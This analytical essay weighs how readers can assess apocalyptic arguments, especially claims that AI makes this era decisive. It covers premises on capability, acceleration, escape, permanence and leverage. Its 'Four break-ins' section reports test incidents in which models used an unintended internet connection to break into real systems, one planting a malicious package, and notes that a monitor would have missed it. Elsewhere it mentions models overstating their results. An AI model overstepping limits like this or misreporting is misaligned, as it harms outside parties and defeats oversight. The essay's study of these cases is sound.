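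Graves comes closest to meeting the condition that readers can see the whole argument. He praised Cegłowski for laying out Bostrom's premises but corrected some details. For example, Bostrom does not claim that every intelligent machine would want to improve itself, only that doing so would be useful for many goals. Graves also named five propositions and said that if he stopped believing any of them, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. Two of them are that a machine can grow in power without growing in benevolence and that people have strong economic incentives to build machines that pursue their assigned goals as far as possible. Graves admitted that the list was incomplete, so Hanson's objection still has some force.

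Judging each step is harder for readers. One of Graves's examples is a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years, which makes 100,000 visits. Britain's National Health Service deals with about that many people in 3.6 hours, so a machine trained on a year of its data would have the equivalent of 50,000 years of medical experience. Anyone can check the multiplication, but not whether a machine would learn as much from a patient's records as a doctor learns from the patient.

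Graves also guessed that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had played about as many training games as Lee had, but it had played millions against itself. The mistake does little to weaken his point that machines can gain experience quickly, but it would be easy to miss.

One of the five propositions is that AI could improve itself in a feedback loop with doubling times "closer to weeks than to years". A reader can't tell from the reply whether weeks or years is right. Graves himself called the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI "a huge problem", and wrote that people thinking about existential risks have to rely especially heavily on abstract argument.

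Graves did not discuss whether Bostrom's argument had become famous because it was persuasive. For readers who insisted on judging by appearances, he listed ten prominent researchers, including Stuart Russell and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. But if fully judging an argument makes its proponents' robes irrelevant, it makes their credentials irrelevant too, so the list can help only people who haven't fully judged the argument. Graves was right that the resemblances Cegłowski described could not settle the matter. But the check his readers could make was closer to the weaker one in the table, so the resemblances still deserved some weight.

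Graves also argued that outside views are too easy to use against unusual claims that are correct. Somebody who bet against the Wright brothers because so many people before them had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost that bet, but would have won nearly every earlier one. Betting against inventors was sensible for someone who knew nothing about engineering, though an engineer who understood the Wrights' machine could have done better.

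People still do what Graves did. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in The Argument, says that much could be said about Yudkowsky as a person, but that it isn't worth anyone's time when the question is whether humanity is heading for extinction. Setting the person aside is fair to readers as long as they get an argument they can check instead.

### Could a bomb set the air on fire?

Some physicists on the wartime atomic bomb project feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Cegłowski considered this worry legitimate, although it sounded as apocalyptic as any prophecy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicist Arthur Compton's remark that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

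Most of the air is nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can fuse into magnesium and helium, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts, a lot of energy for a single reaction. If this heated the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, the reaction would spread around the world. Nobody doubted that nitrogen could fuse, but the question was whether hot air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost it.

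Edward Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, recalled in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Konopinski's work "put the question really at rest". Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a version of the calculation in August 1946, a year after the first test.

The three physicists compared the rate at which nuclear reactions would heat the air with the rate at which it would cool. Fast-moving electrons in very hot air give off radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. Wherever they were unsure of a number, the physicists chose one that exaggerated the danger. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react every time they met, and that the energy released would heat the air on the spot. Even so, the losses were always greater than the gains. The margin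 became smaller at higher temperatures, but only bombs much larger than any then planned could heat enough air to those temperatures. In such a large volume, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, which would stop the reaction from spreading.

These pessimistic assumptions made the calculation easier to trust. Any errors in the numbers probably overstated the danger, and a small error the other way would not have changed the result. Physicists could also examine every step, but they could not prove that nothing had been left out. The paper ended by calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a good experimental basis. Earlier in 1946, Percy Bridgman, who won that year's Nobel Prize in physics, had worried about a planned underwater test. He thought even the best minds lacked the imagination to foresee what might happen in such unfamiliar conditions.

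Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg make a similar point about all such calculations in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). A risk assessment gives the chance of disaster assuming that its main argument is correct. Suppose a calculation puts the chance at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it is seriously flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

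Later work made a mistake about the atmosphere much less likely. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction under any circumstances. The oceans would need twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then igniting them would take a 20-million-megaton bomb.

None of these physicists had to decide how closely the fear resembled the Book of Revelation. A critic who dismissed it because of the resemblance would have been right that the air would not burn, but would have dismissed it just as confidently if the calculation had shown energy gains greater than losses. Since the warning turned out to be false, the episode doesn't support other apocalyptic warnings, but it does show that people can settle one by examining its content.

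### Evidence that you are reasoning badly

Yudkowsky's equation assumes that readers can tell how good an argument is, but they sometimes have reason to doubt that they can. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, David Christensen (2010) describes a junior doctor who makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor should be less confident until he has rechecked his reasoning, even though his lack of sleep has nothing to do with the patient's illness. In *Formulating Independence*, Christensen explains that evidence about how reliably a person is thinking about a subject is called higher-order evidence.

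In Christensen's most striking case, the argument is a proof. You learn that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and you see that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell you that they put a drug in your coffee that makes 80 per cent of people get nearly all such puzzles wrong while feeling normal. You have seen videos of these people confidently defending absurd answers. You may be among the other 20 per cent, and you still have the proof. But Christensen argues that you should become much less confident, and must at least partly "bracket" your reasons, meaning set them aside. Otherwise you could reason, as the people in the videos do, that your answer is correct and the drug therefore hasn't affected you.

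This differs from learning about Pollock's red lamp, because learning about the lamp makes an object's appearance a poor guide to its colour. The drug doesn't change the logical connection between the facts about Ferdinand and the conclusion, but you can no longer trust yourself to recognize it.

Weatherson disagrees, because you still know the two facts about Ferdinand, they still prove that he is not a bull, and the drug gives you no reason to doubt the rules of logic. He thinks Christensen's conclusion follows only if your judgement screens off the evidence behind it, leaving you with just the fact that you judged as you did, and he argues that judgements do not screen off evidence in this way.

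The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes two main ways of resisting Christensen's conclusion. One is to hold that people who reasoned correctly should stay confident. The other is to hold that they should keep believing their answer while also believing that their evidence probably doesn't support it. Sophie Horowitz objects that someone who repeatedly did the latter could look back, count all their answers as correct, and conclude from this perfect record that nothing had ever impaired their reasoning.

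Christensen's view is more convincing when something depends on the answer. In one example, Aisha is flying a small plane and calculates that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Then she notices that she is high enough for lack of oxygen to be affecting her mind, and she knows that pilots at this altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Even if her calculation is correct, it would be reckless to rely on it and set off over the Pacific.

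Higher-order evidence of this kind shows that the reader may not know how good the argument is, which lowers *d* in the checking calculation. It doesn't refute the principle of screening off. Suppose a reader who thought she would miss only one unsound argument in 1,000 discovers that people in her condition miss half of them. If the argument comes from a class in which 1 per cent are sound, her credence that it is sound should fall from 91 per cent to 2 per cent. If 20 per cent of the class are sound, it should fall from 99.6 per cent to 33 per cent. The argument's resemblance now matters a great deal again, even though she can still read the whole argument.

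So telling people who are worried about AI that fear is clouding their judgement can be relevant, if there is evidence that fear makes people worse at checking arguments like these. The same goes for investors, whose hopes of profit may make reassuring arguments look better than they are. But Christensen also points out that the effect of higher-order evidence depends on who is reasoning. If Aisha radios her fuel readings to a colleague on the ground, the thin air in her cockpit is no reason for him to distrust his own arithmetic. If he gets the same answer as she did, she can rely on it too.

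## How much of the case that AI makes this era decisive can now be checked?

The physicists who asked whether a bomb could ignite the air had a single comparison to make. The decisive-era claim is harder to check because it combines several claims of different kinds. In 2020 MacAskill complained that the arguments about AI were informal and lacked data, trends or a well-understood mechanism. Researchers have measured a good deal since then, but only for some parts of the case. It has five premises:

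1. Capability: AI will exceed people at most intellectual work.
2. Acceleration: AI will speed up its own development.
3. Escape: AI systems, or the people who use them, may get beyond correction.
4. Permanence: the result will last.
5. Leverage: people alive now can affect the result.

### Why the conclusion needs all five

The claim that AI makes this era decisive depends on three conditions. First, machines must become better than people at most intellectual work. Otherwise, AI might resemble electricity or the railway, which changed daily life without determining what came afterwards. Second, some of the effects must be permanent, because the future stays open if people can undo whatever goes wrong. A tyranny that used AI to rule for eighty years and then fell would be terrible to live under, but it would not settle the long run. Third, what people do now must make some difference to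 the outcome, or this era decides very little.

Dropping the premise of acceleration makes it harder to show that AI or its users could escape correction. It looks like the easiest premise to drop because machines that people improved slowly might end up just as powerful. But slow improvement would give governments decades to notice mistakes and rivals time to catch up.

The conclusion is true only if every premise is, so it can't be more probable than the least probable premise. Suppose someone gives capability a probability of 50 per cent and then, assuming each time that the earlier premises are true, gives acceleration 50 per cent, escape 50, permanence 10 and leverage 80. Their credence in the whole claim is the product, 1 per cent. If new evidence then makes them certain of capability and acceleration, their credence rises to 4 per cent, and more evidence for those two premises can't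 raise it further.

Evidence for one premise can affect another, but it doesn't always help the defender. Faster progress leaves less time for safety tests, which makes escape more likely but also reduces leverage. The proof of a famous theorem, though, has almost no bearing on whether a regime could last for a million years.

### Theorems and office work

The evidence for AI's capability is strongest in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used the company's internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in the subject. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four. Among the top 300 problems,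 counterexamples (single cases that disprove a general conjecture) made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. This is evidence against the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports attempts as well as successes for the results that OpenAI released in October, which makes the successes easier to interpret. The company posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them, about 9 per cent. Of these results, 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent settled special cases. The computing for each result cost very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars.

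Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check proofs, so developers can let a model try thousands of times and reward it whenever a proof passes. Most jobs offer no comparable check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. Epoch published these results on 17 November, three days before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

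The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for OpenAI's October results. But in *The Mathocalypse*, he argues that people who harp on this don't understand how mathematical progress eventually advances science and technology (Aaronson, 2026). He may well be right, though his argument is about what will follow from the theorems. The theorems themselves are not evidence that machines can do a lawyer's or a manager's job.

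Experts disagree widely about when machines will be able to do such jobs. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. These dates are much later than people at AI companies tend to expect. The word "every" explains some of the difference, since a single occupation in which AI lagged would delay the milestone. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the mathematical results. Someone who expects the milestone in 2050 can still accept the decisive-era claim, which allows for decades.

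MacAskill's complaint therefore no longer applies to claims about AI capability. Anyone can look up the trends, and a sceptic can name the tasks that AI systems still fail at.

### Is Anthropic moving twice as fast?

Acceleration is harder for outsiders to check, because the best evidence is inside the companies. From August to October 2026, staff of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported the doubling in its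 opening sentence but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks, which makes the finding sound broader than it is.

The estimate comes from an index that combines a model's results on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central figure as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because other companies tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

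METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping its competitors, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders cannot see the whole argument, so they have to rely partly on METR's judgement, which would not matter if they could check everything themselves. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which makes its judgement easier to trust.

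Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR who did not work on the assessment, draws on it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) to argue that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute half. If computing power grows as before and total progress doubles, better algorithms must contribute three times as much as before. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If a simple economic model gives these equal weight, tripling the rate of discovery without extra computing power requires nine times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve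 times.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, and it varies widely with the starting estimate. Before the final adjustment, the same steps turn METR's lowest estimate of 1.1 into a speed-up of 1.4 for the researchers, and its highest estimate of 2.9 into a speed-up of 23. She writes that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. That conclusion depends heavily on whether acceleration does compound.

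The philosopher David Thorstad had argued against compounding of this kind in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks the claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate needs very strong evidence, and he gives good reasons to doubt it. Ideas get harder to find. For example, continuing to double chip density at the same pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process also moves only as fast as its slowest step, so even highly intelligent machines may have to wait for experiments to finish or factories to produce chips. Physical limits also eventually stop any exponential growth.

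Cotra's model already accounts for ideas getting harder to find and for the need to run experiments, so neither rules out acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue through many doublings, and one fast year is poor evidence for that claim.

Suppose each doubling of AI's contribution to research doubles AI's ability *r* times. If *r* is 0.5, the first doubling leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on, so growth fades and the total is two doublings. If *r* is 1.2, each round is bigger than the last, and growth explodes until some limit stops it. Much of the dispute between Thorstad and his opponents is about whether *r* is above or below 1, and nobody has measured it well. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, conclude that the debate about an intelligence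 explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise, and they recommend running experiments.

Epoch has since tested a related question, whether AI can make discoveries without help. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, chose a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked models that had never seen the method to invent one as good. The models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. The test used a single method, and another might have given a different result. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two further case studies with a similar outcome. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the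 questions rejected the answers.

These findings are compatible with METR's, because METR studied people working with AI, while Epoch tested AI working alone. A research team could double its speed by handing over its programming, even if the AI contributed no good ideas. The speedup might then level off once generating ideas was the only work the team hadn't handed over, which would fit Thorstad's argument. To tell whether this is happening, researchers would have to repeat both kinds of study with newer models. That may not be easy, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

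MacAskill would now find data, a trend and even the outline of a mechanism for acceleration, but most of the important data is secret and the trend is about a year old.

### Four break-ins

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR judged acceleration and danger separately because a model that speeds up research may still do as people tell it.

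The best public evidence about whether models do what people tell them comes from their mistakes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The tests asked the models to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target. The prompts said there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had given the models one.

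Anthropic at first thought the models had mistaken the internet for part of the exercise, but changed its mind after re-running parts of the record with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, which had put a malicious package into a public software library, kept going when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when they made it unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task.

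Other findings are also worrying. Anthropic's pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. One of the four incidents happened in January but did not come to light until August.

But the models never deviated from their assigned task. Anthropic found no sign that they coordinated with other systems, had goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. In one case the model stopped when it identified its target as real, though in most re-runs it continued. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for its two successors.

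The kind of catastrophe that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe would require machines that keep pursuing a goal while people try to stop them. These incidents show a different ability, which is doing harm when nobody is trying to stop them. Suppose we would expect such incidents in 90 per cent of the futures where AI eventually escapes correction and in 60 per cent of those where it doesn't, because model errors and misconfigured tests are common in both. The Bayes factor is then 1.5, and someone who thought escape was 20 per cent likely should raise that to 27 per cent. The percentages are invented, but a much larger Bayes factor would be hard to defend. A model that hid copies of itself to avoid retraining would be much stronger evidence.

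Critics may also wonder how far to trust a company's investigation of its own products. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the incidents independently, and it published the record of the Mythos 5 case for others to examine. The report is embarrassing to Anthropic, but a company that wants slower development across the industry also gains something from showing why a slowdown is needed.

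None of this evidence is about human users who escape correction. The argument about them is that every ruler so far has needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but a ruler who replaced them with machines would not need their consent. This is plausible, and soldiers' refusal to shoot has brought down many governments. But no government has yet replaced its soldiers and officials with machines, so nobody can observe whether doing so would make it safer from revolt. The machines might also be easier to sabotage than an army, or might not obey.

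On escape, MacAskill's complaint has been partly answered, because there is now data about misbehaviour, including comparisons between models. Inferring a permanent loss of control from that data still requires an informal argument.

### What would have to last

Human extinction would be permanent without anyone maintaining it, but value lock-in would last only if some person or machine kept it going. So far, every attempt to make a society's values permanent has failed.

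Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman gave the most detailed argument that AI could change this in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that a sufficiently advanced AI could preserve a complex set of values and act on them for millions of years. Rulers die and their successors often want something else, but an AI is a computer program and can be copied exactly. Suppose a regime keeps three copies of its founding instructions and regularly corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error at a given place between checks, two copies will be wrong there in only about three of every million checks. With five copies, a majority would be wrong in about one of every 100 million.

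This part of the argument is well established in engineering. But it assumes that the copies fail independently, and a war or a change of mind among the leaders could affect all of them at once. An unchanged text can also take on a new meaning, as when judges reinterpret old constitutions. The regime could preserve the machines that interpret the text as well, but that would help only if those machines kept control of the police and the weapons, and nobody with rival machines defeated them. Finnveden and his co-authors accept a version of this condition when they say that lock-in would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself. Whether those powers ever would depends on politics, which the theory of error correction doesn't cover.

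The required stability is also extreme. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, a regime must face a risk of collapse no higher than about 0.7 per cent per century. To have the same chance of lasting a million centuries, it must face a risk no higher than about 7 in 10 million per century. No institution has a record that could support estimates this low, and waiting to see would take too long to be useful. MacAskill's own estimate, that the range of possible futures will narrow by about a third this century, is a considered guess.

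*High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad 2023) raises a similar difficulty for warnings of extinction. People who warn that the risk is very high this century usually also say that an enormous future is at stake, so they have to assume that we live in a time of perils that will end soon. Thorstad thinks the reasons for expecting this are weak. One is that people will grow wiser, but he sees little sign that they will do so quickly or thoroughly enough. Another is that settlements on other planets would survive a disaster on Earth. These would protect well against asteroids, but a hostile machine could follow people there.

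Defenders usually reply that AI would lower the risk. A well-designed superintelligence could spot dangerous pathogens, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a worse machine. If so, one dangerous transition could lead to a very long period of safety, which is the pattern Thorstad asks for. The reply is coherent, but it relies on AI staying both obedient and nearly all-powerful for a very long time, which requires something very like lock-in to be feasible. Someone who doubts that any arrangement can last that long will find the reply no more convincing than the original claim.

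MacAskill's complaint is still almost entirely justified when applied to the claim of permanence. Defenders of that claim have worked out their arguments in far more detail than they had in 2020, and parts of those arguments are good mathematics or history, but there is no trend to extrapolate.

### Ten years or ten million

How much people today can affect humanity's long-term future depends on whether the risk of extinction stays high after this century. Cutting this century's risk from 10 per cent to 9 adds about ten years to humanity's expected future if the risk stays at 10 per cent a century, but about ten million years if this is a time of perils followed by a billion safe years. We can't find out which figure is closer to the truth by experimenting on AI models.

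Experiments can show whether people can change how current AI behaves. Anthropic found that models reasoned with less bias on a separate test after it added more alignment training. It has also built monitors that would have blocked its main incidents. A handful of companies develop the most advanced models, so a few hundred people make most of the important decisions, and a law could bind all of them in a given country. But because these companies compete, one that slows down on its own may only let a less careful one take the lead.

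It is much harder to know whether an action taken now will help in the long run. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky had a great deal of influence, much of it the opposite of what he intended.

In *The Scope of Longtermism*, Thorstad argues that cases like this are normal. The effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict, so they rarely give us a reason to choose one option over another for the sake of the distant future. He makes an exception for the search for large asteroids. Astronomers knew what the danger was, how to look for it and roughly what the search would cost, and they have now found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre.

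Defenders can reply that work on AI only has to get humanity through the next few decades without losing control, and doesn't have to look a million years ahead. People can judge in that time whether monitors catch dangerous behaviour, or whether a compulsory pause gives testers time to find it. This is a fair answer for anyone who already accepts that losing control would be permanent. But MacAskill's complaint still applies to leverage over the long run, where we have nothing like the astronomers' list of asteroids.

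## What should someone do who cannot check the argument?

Most people who hear that AI will settle humanity's future can spend an evening on the question at most. They can't tell whether METR's index is well designed, or whether exact copies of a program could keep a regime going for a million years. Skilled advocates on both sides will sound right to them, but they still have to decide how seriously to take the warning.

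### The case for ignoring a good argument

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay he reposted in 2019, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history when he was young. Velikovsky seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals did, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. Alexander broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks. One might trace Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they could not all be true, so he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology say, and if somebody offers him a brilliant argument against them, he agrees that it makes sense but doesn't change his mind.

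His justification is Bayesian. If false arguments in some field sound as convincing to you as true ones, being convinced has a Bayes factor of 1, and you should keep your prior. If you can detect one unsound argument in ten, being convinced should raise your credence from 1 per cent to only 1.1 per cent, by the earlier checking calculation.

Alexander thinks most people should nearly always reason this way, though he does so himself only in fields he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. A law student who had been researching the history of eugenics commented on the essay that eugenicists had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1927, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic who gave no reasons.

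However, Alexander also says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument is right. That goes further than keeping his prior, since a reader with a prior of 1 per cent still thinks there is a 1 per cent chance. He can also base his prior on the agreement among archaeologists that Velikovsky was wrong. AI research offers no similar agreement, because experts differ by decades about when machines will match people, and some of them are giving the warnings. Someone who ignores every argument about AI will probably fall back on whatever their friends consider normal. Alexander sees this danger too, and notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say astrology doesn't work.

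He also admits that the policy has a drawback. People who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks only they can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong* quotes a story of Alexander's about the same drawback. A security guard works in a shop that nobody wants to rob, and every noise he hears turns out to be the wind. Suppose he hears one noise a night for fifteen years, and one of them is a robber. If he always says it is the wind, he will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time but useless to the shop, because he will miss the robber.

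You can find out whether you are in Alexander's position by reading the best case for the decisive-era claim and then the best case against it. If each convinces you until you read the other, feeling convinced by an argument on this subject is weak evidence that the argument is correct. This applies to reassuring arguments as much as to alarming ones.

### Lessons from conspiracy theories

Philosophers have long argued about whether it is reasonable to dismiss a conspiracy theory just for being one. Generalists hold that people can judge the rationality of conspiracy theories without considering particular ones, while particularists hold that people have to look at the evidence for each. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), who would rather drop the distinction, report that most philosophers are now particularists.

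Harris (2022), in *Some problems with particularism*, defends a mild generalism about conspiracy theories, by which he means only theories that contradict the relevant experts. He argues that nearly all past ones were false, so a new one deserves a low prior. Many also contradict one another. QAnon followers, for example, speculated that Joe Biden was secretly Donald Trump's ally, and also that he had been replaced by a hologram, a clone or the actor James Woods. Harris accepts that evidence can overcome the low prior, but he warns that a theory's fit with the evidence is a poor test, because believers can always say that the critics are part of the plot.

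M R. X. Dentith replies in *Some Conspiracy Theories* (2023) that the failed theories we know about are mostly ones that somebody has investigated, so they tell us little about the rest. Some conspiracy theories turn out to be true. Before Edward Snowden's revelations in 2013, many people dismissed the idea that the US government was collecting huge amounts of data on its citizens. Dentith would treat the generalists' worries as guidelines for examining each theory. In the abstract of a July 2026 conference talk, Dentith adds that generalist accounts cannot be both "true and telling". A low prior may be justified, but it is too weak to support the dismissive attitude that generalists encourage.

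Some of this dispute is about what "conspiracy theory" means. Particularists usually count every theory that alleges a conspiracy, including the official account of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that class has a much better record than the class Harris has in mind. Thorpe and Kallestrup argue in *Genuine Generalism* that both sides are correct given what they mean by the term. "Apocalyptic claim" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean a prophecy with a date or any warning of irreversible change.

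Dentith's objection has little force against prophecies with dates, because nobody needs to investigate them once the date has passed and the world hasn't ended. It has more force against undated warnings, many of which remain unsettled. Harris's argument doesn't fully apply to AI, because it depends on the fact that conspiracy theories contradict the experts.

Apocalyptic claims are best treated much as Patrick Stokes treats conspiracy theories in *Conspiracy Theory and the Perils of Pure Particularism*. He thinks the history of a practice can give people important reasons to reject its claims, but that other evidence can outweigh them. A reader can therefore start with a low credence in any apocalyptic claim while remaining open to evidence for it. Nobody has time to examine every prophecy, but a society can pay a few people to examine the most credible, and Harris points out that they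 can do so while remaining highly sceptical. Refusing to examine any apocalyptic claims would be worse than refusing to examine most conspiracy theories, because nobody could correct the mistake of dismissing a true warning of extinction.

### Signals a non-expert can use

An outsider needs signs of credibility that can be judged without expertise. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, Alvin Goldman (2001) suggested looking at how experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, and their credentials, interests and track records. Levy (2024) objects in *No Trespassing!* that these signs fail in exactly the disputes where people most need them.

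Agreement between experts is much stronger evidence if they judged independently. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own opinion. If one specialist's agreement has a Bayes factor of 3, a second who judged independently raises the total to 9, but one who copied the first leaves it at 3. Goldman also gives some weight to a person who hears the guru's reasons, tries out objections the guru never considered, and still agrees. Someone who cannot check the argument can therefore look for people who examined the decisive-era claim expecting to reject it. Superforecasters did this when they discussed the claim for weeks with worried experts, and they mostly remained unconvinced.

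Levy points out that scientists constantly have to rely on one another, so it takes expertise to tell sensible reliance from herding. Experts' silence is also hard to interpret, since they may ignore a claim because it is foolish or because studying it would harm their careers.

Predictions are easier for outsiders to judge. In Goldman's example, only specialists can say now whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. A long record of correct predictions is good evidence of expertise, even to people who can't follow the method, but anyone who makes enough vague predictions will get some right. Readers can check whether advocates and sceptics say in advance what they expect and by when.

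The predictions people can check may also have little to do with the point in dispute. Levy notes that if your new brake pads work well, that shows your mechanic is good at fitting brake pads, but not that you needed new ones. Similarly, someone's correct forecasts of what AI can do give you little reason to trust them about how long its effects will last.

Goldman thinks that if one expert can answer every objection and her opponent can answer none, a listener may reasonably infer that she knows more. But Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts who lack their skill, and Alexander's experience with Velikovsky supports him. A listener can learn more from whether people answer the strongest objections and admit what they can't answer. Defenders of the decisive-era claim should be able to explain why the danger would ever end, and critics should be able to explain why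 a regime run by exact copies of a program would still collapse. However, an outsider may not know which objections are the strongest, and advocates may answer only the ones they can.

Bias is the hardest of these signs to use, because laypeople often can't find an expert who is clearly free of it, as Guerrero suggests in *Living with Ignorance* (2016).

Levy concludes that such signs only help people extend the trust they already have. He is probably right that outsiders can't use them to settle a dispute that divides the experts. But it is easier to decide whether a claim deserves more attention. Suppose a reader gives a warning a 1 per cent chance of being true, then finds three good signs, each twice as common among true warnings as among false ones. If the signs are independent, her credence should rise to 7.5 per cent. If all three exist only because one group is good at publicity,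 they count as one sign, and her credence should rise only to 2 per cent.

### What 1 per cent can justify

What someone should do depends on the stakes and the cost of acting as well as on their credence. Suppose a government gives a 1 per cent chance to a warning that a new technology will kill a million people. An inquiry would cost 100 million dollars. If the warning is true, the inquiry has a 10 per cent chance of finding a cheap way to prevent the deaths. On average it would save:

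1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,000 lives

That comes to 100,000 dollars per life. If the government is normally willing to spend 5 million dollars to save a life, for instance by making roads safer, the inquiry is well worth its cost, and it would still be worth it at a credence of 1 in 5,000.

The government could instead ban the technology. Suppose this would certainly prevent the deaths but cost a trillion dollars in lost income and medical advances. At a credence of 1 per cent, the ban would save 10,000 lives on average, at 100 million dollars each. It would be worth the cost only at a credence of 20 per cent or more. Someone who thinks the warning is almost certainly false can therefore consistently support the inquiry and oppose the ban. For an individual, the inquiry might correspond to an evening's reading and the ban to giving up a career.

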